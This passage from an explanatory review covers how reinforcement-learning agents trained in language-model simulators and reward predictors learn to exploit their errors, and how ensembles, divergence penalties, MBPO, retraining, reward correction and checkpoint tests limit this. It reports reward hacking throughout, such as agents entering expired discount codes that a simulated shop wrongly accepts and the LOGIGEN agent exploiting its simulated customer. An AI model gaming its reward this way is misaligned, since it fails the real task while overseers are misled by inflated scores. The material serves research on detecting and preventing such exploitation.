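The paper distinguishes ensembles whose members differ in their original training on large amounts of text (*pretraining*) from those whose members differ only in later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times can reveal uncertainty that comes from having few preference examples, but not errors that all the members share from pretraining. For simulators, this suggests that comparing five copies of one model, each fine-tuned on recordings of a shop, would not reveal any error about discount codes that the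 original model already had.

Much of the later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have tried attaching several small scoring layers to one shared model, training several small sets of added weights, and averaging the weights of separately trained models. *Helping or Herding?* notes that the efficient versions it reviews vary only the fine-tuning, so they still have the problem of shared pretraining. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) also describes ensembles as helpful but insufficient.

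*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with language models as judges. The researchers trained a model to solve school-level maths problems, using rewards from several evaluators instead of one. The reward rose more smoothly, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator. The paper suggests that the model learned strategies that worked on all the evaluators. If so, a penalty for disagreement would not have stopped it, because the evaluators would have agreed.

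These experiments involve errors in scores, and a simulator's errors could behave differently. A false page generated by a simulator sometimes contradicts an earlier page, and a judge could detect the contradiction. But language-model simulators also share much of their pretraining, and training against several of them would still reward a policy for exploiting the errors they share.

### Staying close to the starting policy

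The Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting policy needs no estimate of u, but it limits exploitation only indirectly. Its effect depends on how common the exploit was before training. The table assumes that the exploit raises the simulated success rate by 35 percentage points, as the expired code does, and that the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1.

| Share of rollouts using the exploit at the start | Share after training |
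|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 30% | 93% |

The penalty can therefore discourage bizarre exploits, like the movements that extinguished fireballs in Doom, but it does little against exploits that use ordinary actions, like entering a discount code.

The penalty also has little to do with how much a change matters. Going from using the code in 5% of rollouts to using it in all of them adds only ln 20, or 3.0, to the divergence. A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 per token would add 10 over the 1,000 tokens an agent might write in a rollout. A β high enough to prevent the first change would therefore penalise the style change about three times as heavily.

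A penalty for moving away from the starting policy should be most useful when that policy and the simulator were trained on the same recordings, because staying close to the policy then also keeps the agent near pages like those in the simulator's training data. In *DynaWeb*, the agent and simulators were both trained on NNetNav data, but Ding and colleagues turned the penalty off. Even with the penalty on, the agent would have had no protection against errors that come from the recordings themselves, such as a simulator accepting every discount code because every code in the recordings worked.

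## How much do checks against the real environment help?

Even one rejection by the real shop can expose an error shared by a whole ensemble of simulators, if they all accept the same discount code. Developers can use real experience to provide starting points for simulated rollouts, further train the simulator, correct the rewards, or test the trained policy.

### Starting simulated rollouts from real states

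*Model-based policy optimisation* (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts every simulated rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment. The agent acts in that environment and stores what happens. MBPO then picks many stored states at random, simulates k steps from each with the current policy, and uses the results to make typically 20 to 40 policy updates per real step. At regular intervals, it refits an ensemble of models on all the stored data. The agent can therefore practise the end of a 1,000-step task from real states near the end, without ever needing a 1,000-step simulated rollout.

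Janner and colleagues derive a bound that shows when longer rollouts are worthwhile. It compares the real return with the return of a *branched rollout*, which follows the old policy in the real environment up to a random point and then the new policy in the model for k steps. If rewards are at most 1 and h is the effective horizon, the bound simplifies to

J_real(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2h(hdγᵏ + km)

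Here d measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and m is the model's error per step on the states that the new policy visits. The first term in the brackets comes from the old policy's part of the rollout and shrinks as k grows, while the second comes from the model's errors and grows with k. One more simulated step improves the bound only if γᵏd is greater than m, so the first step helps only if m is smaller than d. With a discount factor of 0.99 and d = 0.10, the best k is 69 for m = 0.05, 11 for m = 0.09, and zero for m = 0.10 or more.

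An earlier version of the bound assumed that m could be as large as the model's error on the old data plus 2d. That is always more than d, so under that version it was best not to use the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly the error grew as the policy changed. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified short rollouts. But the bound guarantees little in practice. With m = 0.05, even at the best rollout length, it subtracts about 1,690 from a return that can't exceed 100.

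On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO did best when the length of its model rollouts rose from 1 to 15 steps during training, but fixed one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and 500 steps were too many for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that the model tended to underestimate real returns on all their tasks, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. Short rollouts may not account for all of MBPO's success, since it also uses an ensemble of models and keeps collecting real data.

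MBPO does not work on every task. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine as the original tests. On six of them, the policy never did better than random behaviour, although the same learning algorithm made progress without simulated data. The model's single-step error on those six tasks stayed above 25% of the size of the correct answer, and above 100% on the hopping tasks. Noisy predictions, rather than exploitation, may have caused the failures. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) reports that, with two changes, MBPO beat the version without a model on all but two of the DeepMind tasks. Two variants of MBPO that filter or penalise uncertain predictions had failed in the same way as the original.

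Starting from real states also keeps rollouts close to the model's training data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by adapting each rollout to where the model seems reliable. DynaWeb gets a similar benefit for web agents by starting short rollouts from recorded pages, though the model can still generate a false page at the first step.

### Retraining the model where the policy now goes

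In *data aggregation*, developers run the current policy in the real environment, add the results to the training data, refit the model on all the data, and train the policy in the new model. Then they repeat the cycle.

The new data is useful because it records what the trained policy does. The untrained shopping agent enters an expired code in 5% of rollouts, so 100 real rollouts would contain about five examples. Once the agent has learned to enter a code every time, 100 real rollouts would contain 100 examples, and about 80 of them would show a rejection.

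A few corrections may not be enough. Suppose the original recordings contain 50 uses of a code, 45 of them successful, and the simulator learns only the overall success rate. After 20 new attempts with four successes, that rate is 49 out of 70, or 70%, which is still higher than the ordinary purchase's 55%. After 100 new attempts with 20 successes, it is 65 out of 150, or 43%, and training favors the ordinary purchase again. Giving recent data more weight would speed up this correction. The agent may then find a different error, so the cycle has to continue, and any error it first exploits after the last round stays uncorrected.

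Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to web agents in *WebEvolver*. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempt 1,516 tasks on real websites, then trained it to imitate the attempts it had judged successful. They also trained a second copy on the recorded pages to act as the simulator. The improved agent then browsed again, which supplied new training data for both. Finally, the agent used the retrained simulator to practise tasks it had failed on the real sites, for up to seven steps at a time. The researchers trained the final agent on the successful rollouts from both the simulator and the real sites.

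| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| One round of real browsing | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| Two rounds | 38.2% | 17.0% |
| Three rounds | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| With synthetic rollouts made without a simulator | 39.0% | 18.9% |
| With simulated rollouts (WebEvolver) | 42.5% | 22.6% |

Real browsing stopped helping after one round. Adding simulated rollouts then raised the WebVoyager score by almost 4 points, a modest gain for a test of this size. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two agents would be about 3 points, though Fang and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging two runs. On Mind2Web-Live, the gain over the untrained agent amounts to two tasks.

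Retraining clearly improved the simulator's first predicted page, with GPT-4o's overall grade rising from 51% to 73% between the two rounds. The grade fell slightly for pages three steps into a rollout and rose only from 38% to 45% for pages four or more steps in. The second simulator was trained on more data as well as newer data, so these grades don't show how much the agent's new behaviour contributed.

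WebEvolver (Fang et al.) argues that invented pages are "not a critical issue" in training because the agent needs to learn flexible actions, not perfect predictions. This is reasonable for an invented headline on a news site, but not for an invented order confirmation, because the agent would learn to imitate the actions that led to it. The agent, simulator and judge also all started from the same Llama model, so they could share a mistake. WebEvolver probably limits exploitation mainly by generating simulated rollouts only once, so the agent imitates a single batch of successes instead of going through hundreds of updates against the same simulator.

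Other developers also update their simulators during training. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several examples, including DreamGym, whose store of past experience grows as the agent trains.

### Correcting the rewards with a few real outcomes

Two recent methods use real outcomes to correct the model's predictions without changing the model. Both come from work on automated research, where testing one idea can require training a neural network for hours. Neither involves web tasks.

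*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write programs for machine-learning competitions. Its method, WMRL, rewards the agents with a language model's prediction of each program's score. The paper proves a bound in which any systematic error in the predictions leaves a loss that further training can't remove. To reduce this loss, WMRL also uses real scores, which it gets by running the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts that it compares during training.

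WMRL first fits a curve from predicted to real scores and uses it to correct all later predictions. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really score about 0.5, the reward becomes 0.5. The curve can be flat but never slopes down, so it can't reverse the model's ranking. In the headphones example, the model predicts success rates of 0.55 for the ordinary purchase and 0.90 for the expired code, but the real rates are 0.60 and 0.20. With equal numbers of each in the data, the best permitted curve assigns both routes 0.40, so the corrected rewards favour neither the exploit nor the ordinary purchase.

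The groups with real scores also count for more in each update, and their weight rises when the corrected predictions become less accurate. At a weight of 2, the 10% of groups with real scores make up 18% of the total weight, and at a weight of 4, 31%. Yang and colleagues prove that the systematic error shrinks towards zero under further conditions, but a curve that preserves the model's ranking can't correct a value inversion by itself. The groups with real scores can still teach the agent that the exploit fails.

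The table shows the 9-billion-parameter agent's average percentiles on competition leaderboards, for tasks it had not trained on.

| Source of reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and 10% real runs, no correction | – | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

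Adding the real scores without correcting the predictions helped only slightly. Most of WMRL's improvement came from using the same real scores to adjust and weight the other rewards. Training on the predictions alone still raised real performance well above its starting level. Surprisingly, WMRL beat training on real runs only, but repeated training runs would be needed to establish that advantage.

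Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected their real tests differently in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. Their agent proposed changes to how a small language model is trained, and GPT-6-sol predicted how much each proposal would help, using a list of 100 real experiments in its prompt. After 16, 40 and 64 training steps, the researchers ran the current proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the real results to the list, for a total of 200 real experiments.

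They compared this with two other ways of using the same number of experiments. The gains below are average real improvements on new tasks, in thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a language model predicts text).

| How they chose the second 100 experiments | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated current proposals, in three batches | 17.06 |
| Random experiments, all added before training | 14.76 |
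| Random current proposals, in three batches | 10.84 |

Random checks during training did worse than adding random experiments at the start. Lin, Wang and colleagues suggest that random checks can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce, or can add misleading examples.

They also measured how the predictor's accuracy changed during training, which the web-agent experiments did not. With a fixed list of 100 experiments, the predictor ranked pairs of the agent's proposals correctly 72% of the time after 16 steps but only 37% of the time after 128, worse than guessing. The gap between predicted and real rewards widened sharply after step 64. With regular corrections, ranking accuracy was still 61% at step 128, and the gap stayed much smaller.

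One error accounts for part of this. The predictor predicted a reward of between 0.7 and 1.25 for a certain change to the optimiser of a model called NanoChat, but the real reward was −1.46. Without corrections, the share of NanoChat proposals that used this change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. After the first correction included the change's real result, the share fell to 8%.

This experiment is strong evidence that an agent can learn to exploit a language model's predictions about its environment. Unlike in a simulated website, the predicted outcome here is also the reward, so the experiment can't separate prediction errors from scoring errors. The predictor also makes only one forecast per proposal, while a website simulator has to keep many pages consistent.

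Another option is to train a model only to compare candidates. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 5,000 pairs of programs with known real results. In three systems that search for good programs, using the model reduced the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, while average scores either rose or fell by at most 0.01. Comparing candidates directly avoids errors in predicting details that don't affect the choice. But the experiment tested search among candidates, not agent training, and an agent trained against such a model could still learn to produce programs that the model overrates.

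### Which rollouts to check

Developers can find exploits faster by checking rollouts that score well in the simulator, because exploits score well by definition. Suppose 300 of 1,000 simulated rollouts succeed, and 20 of those successes depend on an expired code. If a developer replays 20 rollouts chosen at random from all 1,000, the chance of including at least one exploit is about a third. If the developer chooses the 20 at random from the successes, the chance is about three-quarters. Where scores vary more finely, as in automated research, the developer can check the highest-scoring rollouts first.

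However, replaying only simulated successes gives a biased picture of the simulator's overall accuracy. Suppose that 252 of the 300 simulated successes would also succeed on the real site, along with 70 of the 700 simulated failures. The real success rate is then 32.2%, slightly above the simulated rate of 30%. But a developer who replays only the successes finds that 16% of them fail, and may conclude that the simulator overestimates success, because this check can't reveal cases where the simulator wrongly predicted failure. The optimizer's curse also inflates the highest predicted scores.

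A developer can correct this by also checking some failures and weighting the two groups by their size. In this example, 84% of successes and 10% of failures would succeed on the real site, so the estimate is 0.3 × 84% + 0.7 × 10% = 32.2%. The developer can check a larger share of successes than failures and still estimate overall accuracy, as long as the sample within each group is random.

### Repairing a model from preferences

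Someone who can't run the real environment may still recognise an impossible prediction. In *RENEW*, published in July 2026, a labeller sees two short simulated rollouts and picks the more realistic one. In a maze, one rollout might reach the exit quickly by passing through a wall, while the other goes around it. A labeller asked which rollout is better at the task might choose the first and reinforce the exploit, so *RENEW* has labellers judge only realism.

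The method trains the model to give the preferred rollout a higher probability. For each rollout, it adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the steps, then converts the difference between the two totals into a predicted preference. If the totals are −2 for the path through the wall and −5 for the path around it, the model predicts a 5% chance that the labeller will prefer the realistic path. If the labeller prefers it, training makes the steps through the wall less likely and the steps around it more likely. To save labels, *RENEW* starts most of its comparisons from states where the members of an ensemble disagree.

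In 10-by-10 mazes, a model trained on a small set of recordings predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. With 1,600 labels, *RENEW* raised accuracy to 97.2%, while comparisons starting from random states raised it to 93.2%. The advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, at 94.9% against 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, *RENEW* improved the model's accuracy, but comparisons from random states reduced it.

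Preference labels carry much less information than real transitions. A model trained from scratch needed about a million preference labels to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real transitions. The labels came from a program that compared each rollout with the true environment, so the experiments don't show how well human labelers would do. The experiments also measured the model's accuracy, not the real return of a policy trained in it.

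The approach seems less promising for web simulators. Most people can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, but they can't tell from a page whether a shop still accepts a particular code, and they might well find "discount applied" more realistic than a rejection. *RENEW* also concentrates on disagreement within the ensemble, so it would tend to miss errors that all members share. It should work better for visible contradictions, such as a total that doesn't match the items in the cart.

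### Replacing free-form text with a database or code

Developers can also prevent some errors by moving part of the simulation from the language model into a database or executable code. Agent World Model keeps the state of its environments in a database. Li, Wang and colleagues list Code2World among the systems that represent digital environments as executable code. In many such systems, a language model writes the program in advance, and a computer runs it when the agent acts. If the program crashes, the language model can use the error message to revise it.

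For the shopping agent, a database would remove several of the errors described earlier. An unwanted phone case would stay in the cart until the agent deleted it. The program would calculate the total from stored prices, so a persuasive note to the seller couldn't lower it. An order would exist only if the agent had placed it, and the reward could depend on the order record instead of a judge's reading of the final page.

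A program can still contain the wrong rules. If the language model omits an expiry check when writing the program, the simulated shop will accept every expired code, and an agent can exploit this more reliably than an error that appears in only some rollouts. Running the program won't expose the omission, because nothing crashes. But developers can write a test that enters an expired code, then add the missing check, which fixes the error in every future rollout. When a language model simulates the shop by generating text, a single edit to that text doesn't fix later rollouts.

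How much of the simulation runs as code also matters. If a language model writes a page in HTML with no program behind it to check the discount, the page can look perfect and still be false. A language model that writes pages from a correct database can still show the wrong price. Even a fully working program will omit some of the pop-ups, delays and stock changes found in real shops. The *LOGIGEN* agent exploited its simulated customer even though its tools and database ran as real code.

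### What a checkpoint test costs

Developers can test whether training has started to harm real performance by saving the policy at intervals and running these *checkpoints* in the real environment. The cost depends on the size of the drop they want to detect. If two checkpoints each succeed in about 30% of n separate attempts, the standard error of the difference between their measured success rates is

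√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

The table applies this to a real drop of 10 percentage points. Its last column gives the chance of detecting the drop if the developer raises an alarm only when the measured drop exceeds two standard errors.

| Attempts per checkpoint | Standard error | 10-point drop in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 1.5 | 32% |
| 200 | 4.6 points | 2.2 | 57% |
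| 400 | 3.2 points | 3.1 | 86% |

With 100 attempts on each side of the comparison, a developer would miss this drop about two times in three. Running 400 on each side takes 800 attempts in total. At three minutes per attempt, that is 40 hours on one copy of a website, or two hours on 20 copies.

Giving both checkpoints the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a drop. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 15 change from success to failure and 5 change from failure to success. The drop is again 10 points, but only those 20 tasks contribute to the uncertainty, so the standard error falls to about 4.4 points and the drop is 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.5. How much this helps depends on how consistently the agents perform on each task.

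Frequent testing causes more false alarms. A policy that hasn't changed will exceed the two-standard-error limit about 2% of the time, so 20 independent comparisons will produce at least one false alarm in about 37% of cases. The optimizer's curse also applies to the checkpoint with the best measured score, so a developer should test it again on new attempts.

To detect exploitation while real success is still rising, developers also need to run the same checkpoints in the simulator. Simulated attempts are easy to run by the thousands, so most of the uncertainty comes from the real attempts.

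### Actions that nobody can safely repeat

All these checks become difficult when a task ends in a purchase, a deletion or a message, because developers can't safely repeat such actions hundreds of times on a live site. They can still test the steps before the final action. In the headphones example, the shop would reject the expired code at checkout, before the agent pays. But this test wouldn't show whether the agent would place the order or wrongly stop one page early.

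Live sites also restrict automated visitors. Fang and colleagues left out some websites because of regional or network blocks. In one experiment, they used Bing instead of Google because Google showed CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles for detecting bots.

Testing a complete purchase requires an executable copy of the site that developers can reset, like the ones in WebArena. The copy runs real software, so developers can check its database to see whether an order exists. But it may lack the live site's fraud checks, payment provider, other customers and recent design changes. If the copy and the simulator both accept a payment card that a real bank would decline, a checkpoint test on the copy will count the purchase as a success. If developers also use the copy's results for training, the agent can learn to exploit the copy's errors too.
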